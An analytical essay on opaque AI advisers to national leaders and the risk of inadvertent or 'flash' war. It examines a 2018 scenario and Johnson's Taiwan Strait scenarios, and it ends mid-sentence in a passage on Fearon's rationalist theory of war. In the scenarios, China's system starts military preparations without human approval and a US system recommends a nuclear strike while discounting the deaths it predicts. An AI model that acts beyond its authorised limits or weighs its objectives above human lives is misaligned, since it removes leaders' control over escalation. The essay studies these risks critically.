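# Opaque strategic AI and the risk of inadvertent war

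## What do "strategic AI", "opacity" and "inadvertent war" mean?

Strategic AI is artificial intelligence that analyses a whole strategic situation and recommends action to national or senior military leaders. It might use satellite images, intercepted messages, ship movements, market prices and social media to advise a president to raise an alert, move a fleet or do nothing. It need not control any weapon. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) introduced the term in *The Machine Beneath*. The three US officers imagined a short nuclear war between the United States and China in which each side's leaders followed the advice of such a system, and nobody could fully work out afterwards why the war had happened. Their scenario requires only ordinary progress in specialised AI, not human-level intelligence.

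It is hard to say how close governments are to this, because they deliberate about war in secret. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) call a direct role for AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", but concede that the claim is speculative. Their evidence is more modest. The consultancy Rhombus Power has reportedly tested software for anticipating an adversary's acts of aggression, and intelligence services already use AI to collect and analyse material that informs leaders' decisions. These uses stop short of recommending what a state should do.

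### Advisers, weapons, sensors and command systems

Most public debate about military AI concerns autonomous weapons. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human help. The definition includes weapons that an operator can still override, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). One example is the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a rapid-firing gun on warships. A human decides when to switch the gun to automatic. Price and colleagues write that it then fires at anything it detects as a target, friendly or hostile. The gun determines only whether an object is a target, whereas a strategic AI addresses whether the country should be fighting at all and leaves that decision to a person.

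An early-warning sensor reports an event but does not recommend a response. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described satellites with infrared sensors that detect a missile while its engine burns, which might give a government a few minutes to launch its own forces before they are destroyed. A nuclear command system, at the other end of the process, consists of the codes, procedures and radio links through which, for instance, a US president's launch order reaches a submarine crew. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep a human "in the loop" there, meaning that no nuclear weapon is used without human action. Erskine and Miller point out that this human could rely heavily on machine advice without breaking the promise.

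In practice, a strategic AI would draw on the sensors' data and advise the person who gives the order. It is a kind of decision-support system, which is software that informs or advises a human who still formally makes the decision. Most decision-support systems are not strategic. The programs that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza, for example, were used in a war that had already begun. Erskine and Miller describe this as the difference between the battlefield and the "war-room".

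The boundaries of strategic AI are unclear, partly because the category depends on use as much as on engineering. A general-purpose language model that drafts memos becomes a strategic AI if a national security staff gives it crisis reporting and asks what to do. Official definitions don't yet account for this. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is about weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall under the directive. The White House had just ordered the Pentagon to review it.

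### Opacity, and who is in the dark

A system is opaque when the people who rely on its output cannot find out why it produced that output. The usual starting point for classifying opacity is *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which deals with civilian algorithms such as credit scoring and spam filters. It distinguishes opacity that comes from corporate or state secrecy, from the reader's lack of technical knowledge, and from the nature of machine learning itself. This list needs adjusting for heads of government in a crisis. They nearly always lack technical knowledge, but they have staff who can explain the output to them, although they may not have time to listen.

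Strategic AI can therefore be opaque for three reasons: nobody can explain the model, its owner keeps it secret, or an explanation exists but arrives too late to read. Which people can't understand the system depends on the reason. The table includes adversaries because they have to guess what the other side's system will recommend, even though they never see its advice.

| Source of opacity | Operator | Leader | Designer | Adversary |
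|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain the model | In the dark | In the dark | In the dark | In the dark |
| The owner keeps it secret | Depends on access | Depends on access | Knows | In the dark |
| No time to read the explanation | In the dark when it matters | In the dark when it matters | Can find out afterwards | In the dark unless someone shares it |

States routinely keep their AI systems secret from rivals. But armed forces increasingly buy AI from private companies, and a company that guards its training data as a trade secret could leave the general who uses the product, and the minister above that general, nearly as ignorant as the enemy. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that when Washington and Beijing classify the technology behind their autonomous weapons, each finds it harder to tell whether the other's systems are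 for attack or defence. Sacks rightly treats the "black box" character of neural networks, the layered mathematical structures inside most modern AI, as a separate problem, because a disclosure treaty would reduce secrecy but would not help anyone understand a model that its own designers cannot explain.

Shortage of time is the least discussed of the three and may be the hardest to remove. Price and colleagues propose an "interrogation capability", a way to ask a strategic AI why it recommended something. They doubt that it would help much during a fast war, because a commander probably could not absorb a complex rationale in time to use it. They also claim that the reasons for human misjudgements in past wars could always be found by asking the person responsible afterwards. That claim is too strong, since people forget, lie and die, although someone can at least question a general.

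### Escalation, and wars that nobody wanted

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one participant considers significant. The definition comes from RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses it to discuss AI. Because the line depends on the participants' perceptions, one side can cross it without noticing.

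*Deliberate escalation* is knowingly crossing such a line in the hope of ending up better off. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy.

*Inadvertent escalation* is a deliberate act that the other side sees as more threatening than the actor intended. RAND's main theoretical example comes from the political scientist Barry Posen, who warned in the 1980s that NATO might attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines for ordinary military reasons during a non-nuclear war in Europe. Soviet leaders, seeing their warning system and surviving nuclear forces shrink, might conclude that an American nuclear strike was coming.

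*Accidental escalation* follows from an event that nobody in charge intended. For example, a bomber crew may hit the wrong city because of a navigation error. RAND also counts cases where troops act on purpose but against their leaders' wishes, because their orders were unclear or they ignored them.

The labels matter because the remedies differ. A threat can deter a government that is considering a deliberate step towards war, but not one that doesn't realise it is taking such a step. RAND says that this kind of adversary needs to be "enlightened" before threats can work. Accidents call for better equipment, training and rules at the front line. The remedies can also conflict, since forces kept ready to punish a deliberate attack may be more prone to accidents.

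An *inadvertent war* is a war that neither side wanted or expected when the crisis began, though leaders chose the steps that led to it. Scholars disagree about whether such wars exist. Van Evera, in *The Anglo-French Seven Years' War, 1756-1763*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, records that some believe they never happen and others think them common. Part of the quarrel is about the role of choice, and here Schelling is the clearest guide: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen kills no one until somebody decides to respond to it. Schelling concluded that preventing accidents is only half the job, and that the other half is constraining the decisions that accidents set off. (Schelling's own label was "accidental war", which rather invites the confusion he was trying to clear up.)

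A *flash war* is a war that breaks out and escalates within minutes or hours because machines have shortened the time between warning and action. Whether a war is inadvertent depends on what the leaders wanted, not on its speed, so an inadvertent war can take weeks to begin.

Four invented cases show how the terms apply.

If a short circuit launches a missile from a coastal battery and the missile sinks a neighbour's frigate, this is accidental escalation, but not yet war. The neighbour may accept an apology. If it bombs the battery instead, it escalates deliberately, and a war that grows out of the exchange is inadvertent.

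A country moves 40,000 troops to its border for a yearly exercise. The neighbouring state mistakes them for an invasion force and mobilises. This is inadvertent escalation, because the first country moved its troops deliberately but did not intend to provoke a mobilisation. Knowing its own exercise to be harmless, the first country could then mistake the mobilisation for unprovoked aggression.

An intelligence service reports that a rival will fire its missiles at dawn. The report is false, but the government believes it and destroys the missiles at midnight. This case is the hardest to classify. The government knew it was crossing a line, so the strike was deliberate, but RAND observes that acting on a false report of attack resembles accidental escalation in some ways, and Johnson also finds that a false alarm makes intent harder to judge. It is sensible to classify the act and the war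 separately, with the strike as a deliberate escalation and the war it begins as inadvertent. This case is also the closest to the fear about strategic AI, because if the report came from a system whose assessment nobody could trace, the government could not ask who the source was.

If a government spends a year preparing to seize a province and then seizes it, the escalation is deliberate and the war is not inadvertent. This is true even if the invader expected the defender to give up within a week and is still fighting three years later, because misjudging how a war will go is different from not wanting one.

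### Why fear can start a war

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. It depends on what the adversary believes, and Price and colleagues worry about opaque advisers partly because each side must now estimate the behaviour of a machine as well as a leader. Schelling showed why deterrence becomes harder in a crisis. In calm times a government compares starting a war with having no war at all, but in a crisis it compares starting a war with suffering a worse one that the enemy may be about to start. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that a country would suffer 60 units of damage if it struck first, 100 if it were struck first, and none if it waited and no attack came. Striking first looks less damaging than waiting once the government puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60 per cent. Now suppose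 that both sides have second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and strike back, such as missiles on submarines. Striking first no longer disarms the enemy, so the country might suffer 95 units of damage instead of 60, and the government would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking first looked worthwhile. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Survivable forces promote it by making it safer for a government to wait, which also gives its rival less reason to hurry.

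### What scenarios, wargames and simulations can show

Nobody can run an experiment on a real nuclear crisis, so much of the evidence about strategic AI comes from invented ones.

A good written scenario shows that a sequence of events is coherent and exposes assumptions that readers can challenge one by one. It cannot show how likely the sequence is, because the author controls every event. Schelling judged the thriller *Red Alert*, in which a general manoeuvres the United States to the brink of nuclear war, more thoughtful than any non-fiction on how a war might start. He was impressed by "how plausible a story can be invented", rather than by the chance that the plot could come true. Readers of any scenario should be a little wary, because a skilled author can make even unlikely events seem plausible.

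A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict and face the consequences within the game. The designer sets the opening and the rules but doesn't control what follows, because the players misread each other in ways nobody scripted. CISAC's *Inadvertent War in Europe* analyses one such game, a US-Soviet crisis over Germany that Stanford University ran as part of a seminar in spring 1984. Its stated purpose was to understand how an inadvertent war might occur, and explicitly not to predict whether one would. That aim seems right for the method. A wargame can reveal dilemmas and misperceptions that its designers had not thought of, but a single game is weak evidence of how often they would arise. Players may also take risks that a president would not, because they don't face a real war.

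In a simulation with AI players, software plays the leaders. The software is now usually a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including advice and stated reasons. Researchers can repeat the same crisis hundreds of times and change one detail between runs, which is impractical with human players. The results show how often each outcome occurs with a particular model and particular instructions. They are weak evidence about how human leaders behave, but better evidence about how a strategic AI might behave, provided that the model resembles the one a government would use and treats the game as it would treat a real crisis.

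## How does the war start in the military officers' scenario of 2018?

In the scenario that Price and colleagues published in 2018, two ships collide in the South China Sea, and less than two hours later the United States and China have fought a nuclear war. The story fills about a page of a military journal and is set on 17 May 2024. It is written like a history and gives a time for nearly every event, so a reader can check what leads to what.

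### Two systems fielded in a hurry

In the scenario, by the early 2020s the United States and China both have AI systems that combine data from sensors, human informants, social media and financial markets to predict what an adversary will do. The American systems have passed extensive tests, and the Chinese ones are also reliable, though less rigorously tested. In late 2022 companies begin to sell systems that can also recommend a course of action, and in February 2023 Israel follows the advice of one to defeat an impending Syrian attack. American and Chinese leaders then demand the latest version at once. It has learned mainly by competing against copies of itself, so its recommendations are both good and novel, and past wars are little help in judging them.

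The United States puts its Enhanced Autonomous Recommendation System (EARS) into service in January 2024, before testing is complete. China fields a similar system, the Advanced Military Advisory System (AMAS). Both governments try to limit the risk by preventing their systems from authorising lethal force. But China wants an advantage over the United States, so it connects AMAS directly to its military logistics, cyber operations, satellite protection and energy supply. When AMAS determines that the country should be readier for war, these connected systems begin to prepare without human approval.

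### From the collision to the nuclear exchange

At 04:35 local time, a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship bound for an artificial island. The Chinese ship sinks with secret sensors and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, on board. Several unrelated events happen around the same time. Vietnamese troops are preparing for an exercise within 100 kilometres of the Chinese border. A Malaysian hedge fund has cancelled an order from China's state offshore oil company. At 04:39, online interest in a demonstration against the Chinese government passes ten million hits, a threshold the government set in advance. At 04:45, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts enter the region.

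The story implies that AMAS connects these coincidences and starts China's automatic preparations. At 04:47 EARS reports the results to US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region. Cyber intrusions on its networks have spiked, Chinese logistics systems are starting up, satellites are manoeuvring defensively, and power generation has jumped at China's electromagnetic railgun sites. Chinese warships are heading for the South China Sea. By 05:00 the command, the Pentagon and the White House are discussing how to respond.

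At 05:05 AMAS alerts Chinese military leaders to increased communications between American sensor sites, the regional headquarters and Washington, presumably because the Americans are discussing China's preparations. EARS meanwhile indicates that China might be considering a lightning strike on islands held by American allies, and recommends a higher state of readiness to deter it. At 05:15 American leaders raise the threat level and order a show of force.

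AMAS interprets this as a sign that the United States is preparing to drive China out of the South China Sea. It recommends a limited first strike with cyber, ballistic, hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases. Chinese leaders believe that the American attack could begin at any moment, and at 05:20 they authorise the strike, which AMAS has already planned and prepared. At 05:20:07, EARS warns that Chinese missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike to end the attack. It predicts that China will answer in kind but spare the American homeland for fear of annihilation. The prediction is correct, and by 06:24 the fighting is over, with millions dead and tens of millions wounded.

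At the peace talks, each government claims that it was only reacting to the other. In secret, both try to work out what their systems did and why. The designers had planned "retroactive interrogation protocols", programs that reconstruct a system's reasons afterwards, but they didn't keep these up to date because their military and commercial customers were in too much of a hurry. The designers add that even with the protocols, probably nobody could have traced the reasoning behind every smaller decision.

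People authorise every lethal step. Chinese leaders order the missile strike, and the leaders of both countries authorise the nuclear exchange, although the story omits the American decision to use nuclear weapons first. AMAS acts alone only in starting the non-lethal preparations. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points to an agreement of November 2024 between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The leaders in the 2018 story follow that rule. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), criticises researchers and policymakers for fixating on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglecting more realistic threats. Price, Walker and Wiley described one such threat in their 2018 scenario.

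### The argument in five premises

The story illustrates an argument that Price and colleagues make in the rest of the article. The argument has five premises, though the article doesn't number them.

1. *Competition forces governments to field strategic AI early.* The authors imagine generals explaining to Congress, after a defeat, that they had a system as capable as the enemy's but were still testing it. They compare the situation to automated trading, where errors can be devastating but the algorithms give each firm an advantage most of the time, so no firm wants to be the first to give them up.

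2. *The systems are opaque.* Their designers cannot fully work out how they reach a decision. The authors' best example is the investment company Man Group, which at first quarantined a trading system because its engineers could not explain its trades. The company adopted the software widely after test runs kept making money, and not because anyone had found an explanation.

3. *Leaders defer to the systems when time is short.* They follow the advice as a driver follows a map application, without understanding how it chose the route, because it is normally right. The authors add that people judge rare catastrophes badly and take bigger risks in a hurry. A system with a good average record could therefore lead them to accept a small chance of disaster that they would refuse if they had time to think about it.

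4. *Each side misreads the other.* During the Cold War, American and Soviet experts studied the personalities of each other's leaders to make deterrence work. If a system's own designers hardly understand it, a rival who has never seen it has even less chance of doing so.

5. *Nobody can recover the cause afterwards.* Without the system's reasons, investigators cannot tell where the miscalculation lay.

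The conclusion is that two states could fight a war that neither wanted and that neither can explain.

The fifth premise concerns what happens after the war, so it cannot help cause that war, but it may help cause the next one. In the story, both governments scrap EARS and AMAS, but Russia and Iran keep developing their own systems. Eventually almost every country has one, although nobody has learned what went wrong.

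In the argument, opacity means that a leader cannot check the advice of the country's own system and that the adversary cannot predict that advice. But governments could also rush a transparent system into service, follow its advice too readily and misjudge their enemies. The paper's own examples of misjudgement involve no computers. Hannibal expected Rome to sue for peace after a few heavy defeats. The United States thought it could deter Saddam Hussein from taking Kuwait, while he thought it would not respond. The argument therefore depends on whether opacity makes such mistakes more likely or harder to correct, which is difficult to judge from the premises alone.

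### How much of the war is due to opacity?

One way to find out is to imagine the same morning, except that every recommendation from EARS and AMAS comes with a truthful account of the evidence and aims behind it. Each country's leaders can read the account from their own system but not the one from the other side's.

Even if AMAS could explain its decisions, the collision and China's automatic preparations would still happen. AMAS might have had an excellent explanation for raising power at the railgun sites, but nobody had to approve the decision, so nobody had a reason to read the explanation. The problem at this step is that AMAS is connected directly to the systems it controls. If a Chinese officer had had to approve each measure, the Americans would probably have seen fewer alarming signals by 04:47, even with AMAS just as opaque. The preparations also shorten the crisis later. At most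 seven seconds pass between the Chinese leaders' order and the American warning of missiles in flight, which is possible only if the strike was ready before anyone approved it.

An explanation could most easily have changed the American decision to make a show of force. Washington had 28 minutes between the first alert and the order. EARS warned only that China "might be considering" a strike, and a truthful explanation would have listed the evidence. An adviser could then have pointed out that a cautious military might take the same measures after losing a ship full of secret weapons. The alert also described the Chinese logistics systems as automated, a hint that no Chinese leader had ordered them to start. American leaders might still have chosen a show of force, because it is a standard way to deter an attack, but they would have known how weak the evidence was. They could also have telephoned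 Beijing, but in the story neither government calls, messages or warns the other before the missiles fly.

China's decision to strike is a harder case. Opacity certainly mattered, because the leaders could not find out why AMAS mistook a show of force for the start of an attack. The case for striking first depends on how likely the enemy attack is (above 60 per cent, in the earlier example), and a leader can't learn from a bare warning whether the system's estimate is 55 per cent or 95. A truthful AMAS might also have reported that the American alert came after its own preparations and was probably a response to them. But only five minutes passed between the American order and the Chinese one. In that time AMAS had to detect the American activity and recommend a strike, and the leaders, who feared that any delay would be fatal, had to decide. Speed probably mattered more than opacity, since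 an explanation would have helped only if it was very short and somebody had asked for it.

By 05:20:07 the attack is real and EARS reports it accurately, so the threat needs no explanation. The missiles will land in 73 seconds, but the Americans do not have to decide on nuclear war by then, although the story implies that they do. The United States has nuclear-armed submarines that would survive an attack on bases in the Philippines, and the story gives no reason why its leaders could not wait an hour or respond without nuclear weapons.

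A truthful account of EARS's aims might have been useful at this point. EARS predicted how the exchange would go and recommended it anyway, so it presumably gave more weight to ending the attack than to the millions of people who would die. A president who knew about that weighting could have rejected it. Price and colleagues touch on this problem when they note that designers find it hard to confirm that a system's outputs reflect its intended goals. Yet they also describe the outputs of EARS and AMAS as "arguably proportional" and similar to the systems' design goals, which suggests that the designers' goals were part of the problem.

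The investigation after the war fails mainly because of the AI's opacity, together with the neglected interrogation protocols. But the investigators have lost less than the scenario suggests. The story explains fairly clearly how the war began. China's preparations alarmed the Americans, whose response then alarmed the Chinese. Anyone with a record of the alerts and orders could write the same account, and could ask the surviving leaders why they agreed to those decisions. They still wouldn't know why AMAS interpreted the American alert as it did. That is an important gap, particularly for anyone who wants to build a safer system, but it is much smaller than not knowing what caused the war.

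Truthful explanations might have changed three human decisions: the show of force, the Chinese strike and the nuclear reply. They had the best chance of changing the first. A telephone call might also have changed all three. The authors concede that the nuclear exchange would probably not have happened if each system had recommended contacting the adversary along the way. The systems could have given or omitted that advice whether they were completely opaque or transparent.

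Explanations would have made a bigger difference if each government had also received those from the other's system. At 04:47 the Americans would have learned that a machine had ordered China's preparations as a precaution, and much of the rest of the scenario would make no sense. But this would require enemies to communicate and to believe each other, which is unlikely when both governments keep their systems secret and don't even telephone each other.

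### Johnson's flash wars in the Taiwan Strait

James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, has published several versions of a similar story. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) sets it in 2025. A version also opens Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023). In the book, according to the review *Nuclear Deterrence* (Arms Control Today, 2023), the war takes less than two hours and nobody on either side can explain it afterwards. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) moves the date to 2030 and changes little else.

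The war begins at 06:30, when a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with and sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel gathering intelligence in Taiwan's waters. American officials had visited Taipei the day before. Within 20 minutes, automated accounts, faked videos and false-flag operations (acts disguised as someone else's) have pushed the crisis past a limit Beijing had set. By 07:15, Chinese logistics systems are starting automatically, as in the 2018 story, and vehicles carrying China's nuclear missiles are moving. At 07:20 the American system, SPRS, recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the strait. At 07:45 the Chinese system, SIAS, recommends a limited non-nuclear strike on American forces, including those on Guam, and Chinese military leaders approve it five minutes later. At 07:55 SPRS warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear strike.

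Johnson (2025) reuses the title "2030 Flash War" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, but changes much of the plot. In this version, the two AI systems belong to China and Taiwan, and the crisis lasts up to two days.

| | 2018 scenario | US–China flash war (2022–2024) | China–Taiwan flash war (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A Vietnamese fishing vessel sinks a Chinese ship by accident | A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel |
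| What the AI does | Starts China's preparations, interprets the enemy's moves, recommends each escalation | Much the same, amid a flood of disinformation | China's system treats the collision as deliberate; Taiwan's response triggers coastal missile batteries automatically |
| Where humans stand | Leaders approve every lethal step | Leaders approve the show of force and the Chinese strike | Operators can't keep up and struggle to assert control |
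| Time from collision to nuclear war | Under two hours | About an hour and a half | Within 48 hours |

The US–China version doesn't independently support the 2018 scenario. It follows the same plot in the same order, down to the increase in American "communication loading" that the Chinese system treats as a warning sign, and the notes to the 2024 article trace the scenario only to Johnson's own earlier essay. It does usefully add the movement of nuclear missile vehicles, which gives the American system a better reason for alarm than anything in the 2018 story. It also adds disinformation, which shows that false data could lead even a system that accurately reported its reasoning to a false conclusion. SPRS was built to support decisions in areas such as logistics and energy, yet, strangely, it is recommending nuclear war within the hour. Johnson doesn't comment on this, but it is a believable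 way for a modest decision-support system to become a strategic AI.

In a footnote to the 2024 article, Johnson mentions an alternative in which American or Chinese commanders gain time to think and the war does not happen. The footnote is important because it means the outcome depends on a choice that people in the story are free to make.

The China–Taiwan version relies least on speed, which makes it less convincing. The crisis lasts forty-eight hours, long enough for leaders to meet, question their advisers and telephone each other. Johnson has both systems favour a quick response over diplomacy, but does not explain why the leaders go along with it for two days. The story also ends in a "limited nuclear exchange" although Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and it never describes how another nuclear power enters the fight. The note concludes that opacity can lead to misinterpretation and overreaction,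 but in the plot the automatic missile batteries do more visible harm than anyone's inability to get an explanation.

A companion scenario, "Operation Island Freedom", is further removed from strategic AI. In it, China deliberately invades Taiwan, and only the use of nuclear weapons is unintended. In the 2025 version, the AI on an American warship mistakes a reconnaissance flight by Chinese drones for an attack and destroys several of them. China's systems recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which takes place before human operators fully understand the situation. Because AI systems also do some of the shooting, the story is mainly a warning about autonomous weapons, which the leaders in the 2018 scenario had been careful to avoid.

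In another of Johnson's scenarios, from *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (2022), nobody relies on strategic advice from a machine, at least at the start. China is rehearsing a nuclear strike on Taiwan, and the United States activates hidden software in Chinese military networks to find out whether the rehearsal is genuine. China discovers the intrusion and mistakes it for the start of an attack, because the networks control both nuclear and conventional forces. AI helps the Americans break in, but it does not assess Chinese intentions. Ordinary secrecy leads to the same kind of misreading as in the flash wars.

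### What an invented story can prove

Many governments and experts treat human control over lethal force as the main safeguard against an AI-driven war. The 2018 scenario shows that this safeguard does not guarantee peace, because people approve every lethal act in it and the war happens anyway. The scenario doesn't have to be likely to show this, since a single coherent counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee.

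Six steps follow the collision in the scenario: China's preparations, the American alarm, the show of force, the Chinese system's misreading, the Chinese strike and the nuclear reply. If each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, which seems generous, the chance of the whole sequence after a given collision is about 26 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it falls below 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they do not measure the danger of war in general, because a crisis could reach the same end by many other routes. But a story can seem more probable than it is, because each step looks reasonable when the reader gets to it and few readers multiply the chances together.

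In the paper on counterfactual thinking, Johnson acknowledges that a vivid, specific description of an event makes people more confident it will happen, and that a prediction grows less reliable as its chain of causes grows longer. Johnson declines to give probabilities for the paper's scenarios, and considers vividness partly useful because it can make officials consider dangers they would otherwise dismiss. That may be true, but a vivid story would be just as persuasive about a danger that did not exist.

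Johnson is less careful in the 2024 article. He admits that fictional scenarios rest on hypotheses that nobody can falsify and that they can be unrealistic and contrived, and he says the flash war is meant to illustrate and test assumptions, not prove them. Yet he concludes that, between two theories of nuclear crises, his scenarios support the one in which even low-level fighting between nuclear powers carries a risk of escalation that nobody can remove. A story can't support a theory in this way if its author used the theory to write the plot.

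Fiction can influence governments without proving anything, so its hidden assumptions matter. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* reports that *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 novel in which China occupies Hawaii, prompted three government investigations and changes in military training, according to its creators. In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, reviews *Ghost Fleet* and two other novels about war between the United States and China, and argues that fiction "smuggles in assumptions and theories" that deserve the same scrutiny as those in non-fiction. Jacobsen complains that new technology seems magical in all three books, and that none of them can end its war without a contrivance.

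Both complaints apply to the 2018 scenario. EARS and AMAS process a whole region's data within minutes, and the war stops because EARS has correctly predicted that China will go no further. The leaders also accept every major recommendation. If one of them had refused or asked for ten more minutes, there might have been no nuclear exchange, and the scenario would have illustrated its argument poorly.

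To find out whether opacity made the war more likely, researchers would have to put leaders through the same crisis many times, explain the AI's advice in only half of the runs, and compare how often leaders went to war with and without the explanations.

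## Have states gone to war, or come close, by mistake?

Scholars have argued for a century, mostly about the First World War, over whether states have ever ended up in a war that neither side wanted. The Cold War provides another kind of evidence, because computers several times gave false warnings of a nuclear attack and someone had to decide whether the warning was real.

### The case for inadvertent war

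The American political scientist Alexander George argued that leaders can authorise a war during a crisis even though none of them wanted one at the start. Each government wants to get its way without a war, but the steps it takes to get its way may lead to one. George therefore advised leaders to limit both their demands and the means they use to press them. According to E-International Relations, his example of good practice was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy blockaded the island instead of bombing the Soviet missile sites. Bombing would probably have looked like open hostility and could have led to an inadvertent war.

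During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously recommended an attack. Kennedy was wary, partly because he had just read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the start of the First World War, according to the Los Angeles Times article *100 years after World War I, what have we learned?* (2014).

George also applied the idea to the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. That May, Soviet officials wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff flew to Syria within days and found no such build-up. President Nasser was already sending troops into Sinai, and the finding made no difference, probably because he had by then committed himself in public. He went on to expel the UN peacekeepers and close the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel attacked on 5 June.

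Barry Posen's work on inadvertent escalation explains how such a spiral can develop without a malfunction or a disobedient officer. Johnson lists Posen's three causes: the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less safe; the confusion of war; and military doctrines that favour attack. But Posen was writing about how a conventional war might turn nuclear, so the two sides in his cases are already fighting. His theory therefore supports the second half of the 2018 scenario better than the first.

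### Did anyone mean to start the First World War?

On 28 June 1914 an assassin with links to Serbian intelligence killed the heir to the Austrian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary, with German backing, declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilised to protect Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and on Russia's ally France, and Britain joined when German troops entered Belgium.

The historian A.J.P. Taylor called the outbreak of the First World War "war by timetable". According to a summary by People for Nuclear Disarmament, a campaign group that finds Taylor persuasive, he argued that the mobilisation plans of Germany, Austria, Russia and France interacted in ways that decision-makers could not have foreseen until it was too late. Germany's plan for a war with Russia, for example, began with an attack on France. On this account, the danger came from opacity even without computers, because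 the officers who wrote each plan understood it but nobody understood what the four would do together. A Cold War article in The New York Review of Books warned that American and Soviet warning systems could likewise drive each other to ever higher alert, and claimed that "precisely" this had happened in 1914.

The diplomatic historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that the First World War began by mistake, a question he debates with Jervis and colleagues in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He notes that the continental governments gave little thought to the terms of a settlement. If hardly anyone was seriously negotiating, military timetables can't have overwhelmed the negotiations. He adds that states compromise because of the danger of war, so a government that moves towards the brink may be bargaining and still be in control.

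In *History Teaches*, Trachtenberg also questions the theory of crisis stability. He denies that the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", which Schelling analysed, was ever a major problem in international politics. He argues that its historical support came from a reading of July 1914 that the evidence contradicts. If he is right, the reasoning behind striking first is logically sound but has never caused a great-power war.

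Other historians think Germany wanted the war, and so reject the view that it was inadvertent. In the 2017 forum, Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because they might not get another chance before Russia became too strong. Stephen Schuker largely agrees, and makes a similar case in TIME's *What Historians Get Wrong About World War I* (2014). Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), takes a middle position. He argues that key members of the German elite did not believe in a preventive war, but that Austria attacked Serbia deliberately, and that misjudging a war's length doesn't make it an accident.

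Trachtenberg and George disagree less than they seem to. Trachtenberg also rejects the idea that wars happen just because an aggressor decides to start one, and sees war as the outcome of a political process that may last years. He cites with approval an argument that Hitler blundered into a world war in 1939 through moves meant to prepare for a much later conflict. He rejects the idea that war escapes political control, but his view allows for a war that leaders choose step by step without wanting the result, as in the 2018 scenario. The First World War is therefore a disputed example of inadvertent war, and it does not clearly show machinery taking control from leaders.

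The same disagreement affects policy on Taiwan. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) criticise what they call the "accidental war fallacy" and warn that Taipei and Washington may weaken deterrence if fear of accidents makes them too tentative. In Quillen's *Interview with Dr. Joel Wuthnow*, Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, considers a "war of chance" more likely than one that Beijing chooses. If American forces mobilised after a collision, Chinese leaders might expect an attack and strike first. But his main historical example, the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance aircraft, ended peacefully after weeks of diplomacy, while leaders in the 2018 scenario have less than an hour.

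### Why rational leaders might fight

The most influential theory of how rational governments end up at war hardly mentions accidents. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. Both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war would produce, so a theory of war has to explain what stops them from agreeing.

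Suppose two states dispute something worth $100 and fighting would cost each of them $20. If they are evenly matched, each can expect a war to bring in $50, or $30 after the cost of fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better than fighting. But if each side is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

More generally, let *p* be state A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Because war is costly, this range always exists when the two sides agree about *p*. If A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, the range disappears once *p* + *r* exceeds 1 + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In the example, this happens when their estimates add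 up to more than 140 per cent.

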